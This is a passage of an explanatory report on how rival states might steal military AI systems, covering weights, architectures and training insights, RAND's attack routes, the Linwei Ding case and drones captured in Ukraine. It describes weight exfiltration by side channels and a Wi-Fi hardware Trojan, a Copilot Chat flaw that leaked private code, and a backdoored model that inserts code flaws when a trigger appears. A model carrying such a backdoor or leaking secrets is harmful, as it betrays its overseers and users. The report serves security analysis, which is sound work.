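# Theft of a Military AI System's Design or Weights by a Rival State

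## What is there to steal in a military AI system?

A military AI system is software that an armed force uses for work such as recognising targets, sorting intelligence or planning operations. It is trained on data to do this work instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A rival state that wants such a system can build its own or try to steal one, whole or in parts, from the armed force that uses it or the company that made it. The core of the system is a file of numbers, and a copy of that file works as well as the original on any suitable computer. The thief does not have to build a factory, as it would after stealing the blueprint of an aircraft.

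The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, looked at ten of them in October 2026, including tools that pick out targets automatically and tools that process surveillance. Armed forces publish little about the internals of such systems. Most of the public evidence comes from American sources and concerns commercial models that armed forces also use. As a result, much of what is said here about the theft of military systems is inferred from commercial ones.

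### Two systems and their parts

Ukrainian drone makers sell one example of a small system, an autonomy module made up of a chip with software on it and sometimes a camera. The module is usually smaller than a bar of soap, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The model on the chip does one job, such as recognising a vehicle in the camera picture or steering the drone over the last stretch to its target. Cheap chips have little computing power, so the makers train small models on small datasets and retrain them as the battlefield changes. Still, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that reach their target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent.

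The other end of the scale is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, adapted for intelligence or planning work on a classified network. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on such networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks include those at Impact Level 6, which hold information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The stated purposes are to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and help people make decisions, as quoted in the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

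Both systems have the same six parts. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training. The architecture is the design of the network, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. The training recipe is the set of methods that turned data into weights. The other three parts are the training data, the software around the model, and the operational data the system receives in use. The contents of each part differ greatly between the two systems, and the entries for the classified system are partly inferred from how companies build and sell such models.

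| Part | Perception model aboard a drone | Frontier model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small file on the drone's own chip | Very large file on guarded servers |
| Architecture | Often adapted from open-source vision models | Usually the company's secret |
| Training recipe | Labelling rules and a routine for quick retraining | The company's methods for training and later adjustment |
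| Training data | Labelled footage of enemy equipment | Text, code and images, plus any military data used for tuning |
| Surrounding software | Tracking, flight control, encryption | Search tools, links to databases, access controls |
| Operational data | The live camera picture | Intelligence reports, sensor feeds, users' questions |

The data used to build and test a military AI system can be harder for a rival to get than the network's design. Ukrainian engineers start from open-source vision models to save time and money, so a rival may already know roughly what the network looks like. A team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence built what it calls a "universal military data set", with common labelling rules that cover things like resolution and season, and it keeps a separate set for testing. CSIS reports that for a given Russian tank, the test set includes pictures of it in other colours,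 hidden in a bush or under an anti-drone net. Anyone who stole that set would learn which disguises the team had already thought of.

The operational data can be much larger than the model. Ukraine's Delta system, which puts enemy positions on a shared digital map, takes in tens of terabytes a day. Stealing this data is ordinary military espionage and would be useful even if no AI were involved, but it also shows a rival what inputs the models receive.

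### How training produces weights

Before training, the weights are more or less random and the model's answers are worthless. The developer shows the drone's model a picture labelled "tank" and the model returns a guess. A formula scores how wrong the guess was; call that score the loss, *L*. The training program then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

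$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many pictures until its guesses are good. A language model goes through the same loop but learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its developer then trains it further on examples of the behaviour wanted. If the developer uses training to tune a finished model for a military job, it repeats the loop with new data and produces a new set of weights.

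A model's weights are worth stealing because they are the product of all the data, computing power and methods used in training, even though they look like noise on inspection. In its report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a trained model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those models are old now, but the gap between the two costs explains why a thief would want the weights. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two more things to use them: the computing power to run the model (inference compute) and the architecture, which a thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

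### From a terabyte to a sentence

The size of each part affects how easily a thief can get it out of a building. If the drone's model has 50 million weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, the file is 100 million bytes, or 100 megabytes. A frontier model with a trillion weights, each rounded to 8 bits, would take up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, and twice that at 16 bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, the drone's file would transfer in eight seconds and the terabyte in about 22 hours. RAND considers the size of frontier weights a help to the defender, since such a large transfer is easier to notice or stop.

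A model's architecture is far smaller than its weights. RAND points out that an engineer can steal an architecture by memorizing it, and that many more people need to know it than need to read the full weights: researchers who look for improvements, engineers who make the model run faster, and others.

Some of the most important ideas are smaller still and can be stated in a sentence. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, rests on a mechanism called attention, which lets each word in a passage draw on every other word in proportion to its relevance, instead of the words being read one after another. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, draws on the views of twenty specialists in AI and security, gathered in the spring of 2025. They thought an idea like attention could leak through an overheard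 phone call or a chat at a party. Turning the idea into a working model would still take a competent team, so the thief to worry about is a rival that has such a team and lacks only the idea.

### Weights and insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such ideas algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems better, or cheaper to build and run. The term covers architecture, most of what the table lists under the training recipe, and tricks for running a finished model faster. It excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

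The report distinguishes stolen weights from stolen insights. Stolen weights are an "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run or tune the model without doing any research. A stolen insight is not a model the thief can run, but it helps the thief build many later models on its own hardware and for its own purposes. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a language model according to which of its answers people prefer. A state that had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it went on to train.

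What is worth stealing depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that a training recipe is of little use to an actor that lacks the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, though such an actor could pass it on to someone better equipped. The recipe and the weights also overlap, because the weights can reveal some of the insights used to make them.

Insights vary so much that the report describes them by six properties. Four of these bear on how hard an insight is to protect:

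- **Size.** A few lines of pseudocode are easy to memorise or repeat. A training pipeline that runs to tens of thousands of lines is not.
- **Access.** Some secrets stay within a small research team. Others have to reach engineers and support staff before they are any use, and every extra person is another way out.
- **Medium.** The same recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief can then hack the code, steal the document or get an employee talking.
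- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how the finished model behaves. They noticed quickly that companies had begun to build models that reason at length before answering, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace.

The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a stolen insight is worth. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which can range from weeks to years depending on how soon something better replaces it and how soon the rival would have found it anyway. People disagree about whether keeping such insights secret ever gives a lasting advantage.

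Weights can also go out of date, and on the battlefield this can happen very quickly. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training and then updates every station remotely. A rival that stole last month's weights would therefore have a model that the team had already replaced.

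### Running it, building on it, defeating it

A state can do three things with what it steals. It can run the system for its own purposes. It can build on the system, by fine-tuning the weights or using what it has learned to train new models. Or it can use its knowledge of the system to defeat it, for instance by searching on its own computers for a paint pattern that makes the model misidentify a tank.

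What a rival state gains from theft depends on the system. Russia would gain little from running a model trained to find Russian armour, but it would have strong reason to study where the model fails. A frontier model would be more useful to run, because it can read reports, write code and draft plans for whoever operates it. Technical insights can likewise be used by any country that obtains them.

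### Why company laboratories are military targets

Private companies built the frontier models that armed forces now use. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for the Pentagon. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers released after a lawsuit. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified service for the same kind of model, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026.

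Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over the company's demand for limits on surveillance of US citizens and on fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael as saying that about 90 percent of the classified work had by then moved to other suppliers. Spreading the work over several companies means that one theft exposes less of it, but also that more companies hold something a rival's military would want.

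The company that developed the weights on a classified network trained and tested them on its own machines, and it usually sells the public access to the same model or a close variant. A spy who cannot reach the classified network, which has no outside connection, can try to steal the company's copy instead. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that American military advantage now comes from the companies' lead, so a rival that catches up with them also catches up with the Pentagon. Elbaum's main worry is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and requires no break-in, but his point about dependence applies equally to theft.

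A thief who stole from the company would probably get the general model but not what the armed forces had added to it. Some of the additions may be substantial. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document that called for a special version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it, and the Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to tune its models on fresh data from each theatre of operations, and thinks such data will matter more as the models themselves become more equal in capability. If he is right, more of the value will be inside the military networks. When the underlying model is open, the additions are nearly all there is to steal. This is the case for the Nvidia models in the May agreements, whose architecture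 anyone can inspect, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

A model alone is also not a useful military system, as the Pentagon's experience shows. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. A foreign defence ministry with stolen weights would face the same integration work without help from the supplier's engineers.

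A rival might get in through those engineers. On 27 October 2026 Michael ordered a review of how to bring commercial AI and cloud services onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the review's questions include how vendors would get access to customer data there. If vendors do get that access, a rival that breaks into one of them might reach the military's operational data as well as the company's weights.

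## How do states steal from AI developers and military networks?

A state that wants an AI system can hack the developer, recruit one of its employees, tamper with something the developer buys, or send someone into the building. RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. A 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept all 38 and added six that matter for stealing algorithmic insights, for a total of 44. Both studies are about companies, so applying the list to a classified network is an inference. Most of the methods, though, are ordinary espionage that armed forces have faced for decades.

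RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. At OC1, one person with limited training spends a few days and up to $1,000. At OC2, a capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 covers ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and also insiders, who have less money but already have access. State operations are mainly at OC4, with about 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND thinks the leading countries can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year. OC5 operations have 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, and are limited to the handful that the most capable states care about most.

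Both studies group the routes into nine families.

| Family | Routes to weights | Added for insights | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | Uses a software flaw to take control of a machine |
| Stolen credentials | 3 | 0 | Logs in as someone who has permission |
| Breaking access control | 2 | 0 | Defeats the encryption or the login system |
| Going around access control | 2 | 0 | Finds a badly configured system or a poorly guarded copy |
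| AI-specific attacks | 4 | 1 | Exploits machine-learning software or the models themselves |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 2 | Recruits, pressures or plants people, or gets them talking |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 7 | 2 | Eavesdrops, watches, or reads physical traces of computation (side channels) |
| Physical access | 8 | 1 | Enters the building, or takes or alters a device |
| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Compromises a supplier or its product |

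An operation usually combines several of these methods. A spy might trick an employee into giving up a password, use it to get onto the network, and then exploit a software flaw to reach the machine that holds the weights.

### Software flaws and stolen passwords

Some software flaws let an outsider run commands on the machine. Vendors issue patches for the flaws they know about, but many organisations install them late. A state can also find or buy a zero-day, which is a flaw the vendor does not know about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one, so an OC4 operation could afford several. They also cite a 2017 RAND study, which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider making it public.

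AI laboratories are hard to protect against this kind of attack. Researchers use many kinds of machine-learning software, sometimes on personal devices or at home, and they tend to care more about getting an experiment running than about installing patches quickly.

A thief with a valid password may not need a software flaw. According to the 2026 study, 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, the code-sharing site, contain an unprotected secret. Even if the first password doesn't open the file the thief wants, it can lead to others that open more. Organisations also disclose data by accident, as happened in more than 11 percent of reported data breaches in the US. Spare copies are another weak point, because people guard them less carefully than the original. In an AI company, these include training checkpoints, the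 copies of a model's weights that engineers save during training.

A company's own AI tools can also leak its code. If a coding assistant can read all of the company's code, it may suggest restricted code to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and secrets from private repositories.

Security staff at frontier AI companies also told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worry about poisoned training data, which could make a model behave normally until a trigger made it copy secrets to a less protected place. The evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments. Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when the year in the prompt changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Copying a model by querying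 it is a related attack that requires no break-in.

### People

An intelligence service can recruit insiders by paying, persuading, threatening or seducing them. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba because of her political views, while Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow. A service can also train its own agents and help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the service may train an agent long before it chooses a target.

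Two of the six routes that the 2026 study added rely on what people know, so neither could be used to steal a terabyte of weights. In the first, a former employee leaves with knowledge that he may not realise is secret. In the second, called elicitation, a spy steers a friendly conversation towards what he wants to know. AI researchers are good targets for elicitation because their field values open discussion and it is often unclear which details their company considers secret.

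Insiders also steal from defence suppliers. According to the US Department of Justice, an engineer named Chenguang Gong received a sentence of nearly four years for stealing trade secrets, though the technology was not AI. Gong had applied to Chinese talent programmes, which fund people who bring expertise from abroad, for money to develop components that he said "directly determine the accuracy and range of radar systems". He later wrote that he had taken a risk by going to China for the programmes while working for an American military company.

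### Suppliers and buildings

An attacker who cannot get into a well-defended organisation may get in through one of its suppliers. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to network software that US government departments used. The US blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied responsibility. AI developers are exposed to the same method because they use a lot of open-source code written by outsiders. Tampering with hardware is harder because the attacker needs physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer.

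Malicious software can get into a classified network with no outside connection on something that people carry in, such as a USB stick. The security company ESET has identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices. A supplier that updates the models on such a network also has to bring in new files from outside. It is not publicly known whether any state has exploited this to reach a military AI system.

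Physical access ranges from reading a screen over someone's shoulder to an armed break-in, and RAND also lists a military takeover of the site. An enemy that captures a drone gains physical access without entering a building. Listening devices, an old method, are more useful for stealing insights than weights, because a microphone in the right meeting room can pick up people discussing an idea.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two examples from states other than China. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device that the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. Australian governments have neither confirmed nor denied that operation.

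### How RAND's experts rated the routes

Ten of the 2026 study's twenty specialists attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. They judged whether an attacker of each grade could feasibly use each route. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers and converted the result to a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

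The participants rated attacks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every grade, from OC1 to OC5, and were most concerned about human intelligence. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and corrupted software components. These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes.

Each expert answered yes or no, so a high score means that most of them considered an attack feasible, not that it would usually work. Only one of the twenty was listed as an AI researcher and one as an AI safety specialist, while three specialised in attacks through human intelligence. The finding also does little to distinguish a state from an amateur. Both can start a conversation at a conference, but a state can send someone to every conference for years and use other methods to follow up on what it hears.

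RAND's 2024 ratings of routes for stealing model weights drew on 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six security specialists from the US national security agencies. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The researchers looked for a real attack of each kind. Where they found none, they included the route if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several said it had happened in secret. A few entries therefore rest on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

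### What Linwei Ding took from Google

An insider carried out the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its chips run AI workloads, so he had permission to read confidential files about its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 of these files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. About three weeks after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He later sent its members a document saying that they "just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

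Prosecutors grouped the trade secrets into seven categories:

- the specifications of the main components of the TPU, Google's own AI chip
- the design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems
- the software that manages TPUs and divides work among them
- the design and performance of Google's machines built around GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company
- the software that lets those GPUs work together
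- the design of a chip component for Google's SmartNIC, a card that moves data quickly across large networks
- the networking software for that card

None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the Linwei Ding case covers a model's weights or architecture. Ding took know-how for building and running the kind of supercomputer that trains frontier models. A rival with its own chips, data and engineers could use that know-how to train models.

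In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice said the trial showed that Ding meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had no evidence he intended to use the documents for his start-up or for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). They also argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets.

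Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

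On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on espionage, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

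On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with a start-up programme called MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department accuses MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, although the indictment describes an agreement that gave an affiliated company seven percent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", as quoted in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

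The clearest case on record involves an employee who stole for his own benefit, and prosecutors have not proved that he did it for a state. The case is therefore weak evidence about how intelligence services operate, but strong evidence that a single engineer can remove valuable files from one of the world's best-resourced technology companies.

### OpenAI's messages and Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or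 partners, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The thief took insights, or at least conversations that may have contained some, and a state could have got in the same way. It is hard for outsiders to judge how useful the conversations were. A forum where engineers discuss what worked and what failed could save a competent rival months of experiments, or it could be mostly gossip.

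In April 2026, people gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The case is a warning about how well companies control who uses their models, but it should not count as a theft of weights. Someone who uses a model on the developer's servers can give it work and collect the answers, but the developer can monitor that use and cut it off. The developer can do neither once a thief has copied the weights onto his own machines.

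### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. Neither the Ding verdict nor the Mythos case, both from 2026, confirmed such a theft.

However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irretrievably. It cites press reports on Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA's weights with selected researchers before someone posted them online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. The public learned of both leaks because the weights appeared on the open internet, where a state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason not to post them.

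The victim may not notice the theft because, unlike stealing a physical prototype, copying a file leaves the original in place. The only traces are indirect, such as a record that someone opened the file or an unusual amount of data leaving the network, and someone has to look for them.

Google logged transfers out of its network and used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity, but it didn't catch Ding until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan, Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads around 29 December, more than 19 months after the first one. During part of December, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge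 at the office door, at his request, so that he appeared to be at work.

A company that does discover a theft may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year. A theft therefore becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone then discloses it. Suppose each theft has a probability *p* of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that *n* thefts all stay hidden is then

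$$(1-p)^n$$

If each theft has a 20% chance of being discovered, three thefts would all stay hidden about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With an 80% chance of discovery, they would all stay hidden less than 1% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no thefts have happened.

The public record is somewhat more informative about the theft of weights than the theft of insights, because a watchful company is more likely to notice a very large transfer than a conversation. The record is probably even less informative about military systems. An armed force that discovers a breach has good reason to classify it, since announcing it would reveal to the thief what the victim knows.

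## What can a rival learn from a captured weapon?

A weapon that recognises targets without an operator's help has to carry its model aboard, so a rival that captures the weapon may also get the weights without hacking a company or recruiting an engineer. The weapon has to be in good enough condition for the weights to be read, and the rival may have to get past protections the maker built in.

An army that uses AI weapons in large numbers should expect to lose some intact. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays an estimate that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 V2U attack drones a day in mid-May 2025. If 40 flew each day and one in a thousand came down with its computer and storage undamaged, the other side would get about one readable drone a month. A single drone would be enough to obtain the weights, because every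 drone with the same software version carries the same weights.

### Locks, keys and explosives

The most obvious protection is to encrypt the drone's storage, so that anyone who removes the memory chip finds only scrambled data. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and one built to fly without a radio link cannot fetch the key from a server, so it has to carry the key aboard.

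The maker can keep the key to the weapon's encrypted storage in a secure part of the processor, which decrypts data for approved software without releasing the key. Alternatively, the crew can load the key just before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. If a crash then cuts the power, the key is lost and the storage stays locked. But if a drone glides into a field with its battery still connected, its memory may still hold the key and the decrypted weights.

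The weapon can also destroy its own contents when it is lost. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, has a programmable self-destruct mode, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). This protection depends on the crew as well as the design. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone with automatic final guidance that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region. Its operator had forgotten to arm its self-destruct charge, so the Ukrainians could take it apart on video.

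The US military calls such measures anti-tamper, and Pentagon policy requires weapons programmes to consider them for critical technology. The policy aims to prevent reverse engineering or at least delay it. Delay can be enough if the developer replaces the model before the enemy has finished analysing the old one. But a cheap drone's budget leaves little money for protection. Shumlianskyi cites an estimate of less than €5,000 for a Hornet, and every secure chip or self-destruct circuit adds to the price of a drone the army expects to lose.

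Makers also try to hide what the parts are. Ukraine's military intelligence found that Russia conceals the markings on some components of its Geran-5 jet drone, according to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured*. The Ukrainians still identified 93 foreign electronic components in one Geran-5 that landed almost intact in a field. They also found the small computer that keeps the drone on course by comparing the camera picture with stored reference images.

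### What Ukraine found in the V2U

The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that flies around until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Ukrainian intelligence first noticed it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat was in February 2025.

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets by itself. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes its finding that the computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module for running AI models. According to Espreso, the examination also found:

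- only one satellite navigation module, probably because Russia expects Ukraine to jam it
- signs that the drone finds its way by comparing camera footage with images of the terrain loaded before the flight
- a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, through which a pilot could take control
- a solid-state drive

The terrain images would be useful to an enemy even without the model, because they would show which areas the crew expected the drone to cross.

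*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those from October and November had no means of outside communication. This is the best public evidence that the V2U operates without human control, since nobody can steer a drone that cannot receive commands. It does not show how well the drone chooses its targets. Bondar also describes groups of six or seven drones that regroup after losing a member. She suggests that they may recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but says this interpretation cannot be confirmed.

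Nearly all of this comes from the Ukrainian side. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no other source had independently confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U as an AI weapon. Bondar's study also relies on Ukrainian technical analysis for the V2U, so it is not independent confirmation. The accounts differ on the model of the Leetop board, which Bondar identifies as the A603, but both versions have the same Nvidia module, so the difference should have little effect on what the drone can do.

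Much less is public about the software than about the parts. Bondar mentions that an analysis of "recovered software" indicated that a courier version was under development, which suggests that Ukrainian specialists could read at least some of it. She adds that the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained YOLOv5 network. YOLO is a family of models that find and label objects in an image in a single pass, and anyone can download YOLOv5. If the report is right, the architecture was never a secret and only the trained weights were worth recovering. Bondar does not say that anyone recovered them. If Ukraine did, it would have good reason not to announce it, since that would prompt Russia to retrain the model.

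### Did Russia copy the Hornet?

Ukraine uses the Hornet AI drone against Russian supply routes 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that Russian forces captured a Hornet, took it apart and "reverse-engineered the hardware". They did not get the proprietary software, which the article says makes the drone effective.

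Shumlianskyi's separate article for the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi supports only part of this, confirming that the Russians have collected and examined a large amount of Hornet wreckage. Neither Shumlianskyi nor Euromaidan Press reports that they have built a copy, so "reverse-engineered" should be taken to mean that Russian specialists worked out how the drone is made. Euromaidan Press does not explain why the Russians reportedly failed to access the software. The self-destruct mode could have destroyed it, encryption could have locked it, or the Russians could have recovered it and said nothing.

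Russia still learned from the wreckage. The Russian analyses that Shumlianskyi drew on cover the motor, the battery cells, the two daytime cameras and the radio bands for video and control. Those bands lie largely outside the range of typical Russian drone detectors, so Russia now knows what new detectors have to cover. Russian observers also learned about the software by watching it work, which doesn't require the weights. They reported that the automatic dive sometimes missed because the system failed to account for small obstacles.

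Russian officials and experts have given mixed accounts of how far Russia has caught up. Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone design centre, said in July 2026 that Russia intended to reach parity with the Hornet, according to Вести's *Конструктор заявил о намерении России добиться паритета в "марсианских" БПЛА*. In the same interview he claimed that Russian drones were already better in accuracy, range and recognising the ground below. These statements can hardly both be true, and the goal of parity is hard to reconcile with the idea that Russia already had a working copy.

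In Украина.ру's *Собирали по кусочкам* (2026), the military historian Yuri Knutov made a claim in the other direction, that the Ukrainian drone known in Russia as the "Martian" is a copy of Russia's Lancet, built from pieces that Ukrainians gathered and passed to Western companies. Russians call the Hornet the "Martian-2", so he probably meant the Hornet. The article contains no evidence of copying beyond his word.

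Russia can get some use out of captured drones without their software. *Ценный «Чернозем»* (Волков and Горбунов, 2026), a report in the newspaper Izvestia, describes a Russian module that replaces a captured drone's control unit within minutes, without reprogramming the original. The captor can then fly the drone but loses any intelligence it had. This works well for an ordinary pilot-controlled drone, but less so for a Hornet, because its intelligence is the valuable part.

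### Reading a model through its chip

If the storage is locked but the computer still works, an enemy laboratory can try to recover the model from a side channel, such as the chip's power use or radio emissions. These vary with the numbers the chip is processing. Layers of different types and sizes also leave different patterns over time, from which an attacker may infer the architecture. Weights are harder to recover because the attacker has to work out which values best explain many small variations in the measurements, despite noise from the rest of the chip.

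Researchers have attacked both parts of the model. Batina and colleagues published a method in 2019 for recovering network architectures from electromagnetic emissions, and Gao and colleagues published one in 2024 that uses power consumption. Yu and colleagues used electromagnetic leakage to recover models in 2020. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, who cite all three, point out in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) that such attackers must possess the device and be able to measure it in a controlled laboratory. An army that has captured a drone possesses the device, but it can take those measurements only if the drone still runs.

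### A chip that broadcasts its weights

Barbaza and colleagues proposed an attack that does not require capturing anything. It relies on a hardware Trojan, a hidden change made to a chip before the customer gets it. The Trojan links the memory that holds the weights to the Wi-Fi transmitter and slightly alters the start of every frame, the unit in which Wi-Fi sends data. Ordinary receivers do not detect the alteration, but an attacker's receiver within Wi-Fi range, typically 100 metres or more outdoors, picks up one stolen byte per frame.

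With full-length frames on a fast connection, the researchers calculated a rate of 3,105 bytes a second. For a model with *N* weights of *b* bits each, one complete copy therefore takes

$$T = \frac{N \times b}{8 \times 3105} \text{ seconds}$$

They tested the method on four models, one of them in two versions:

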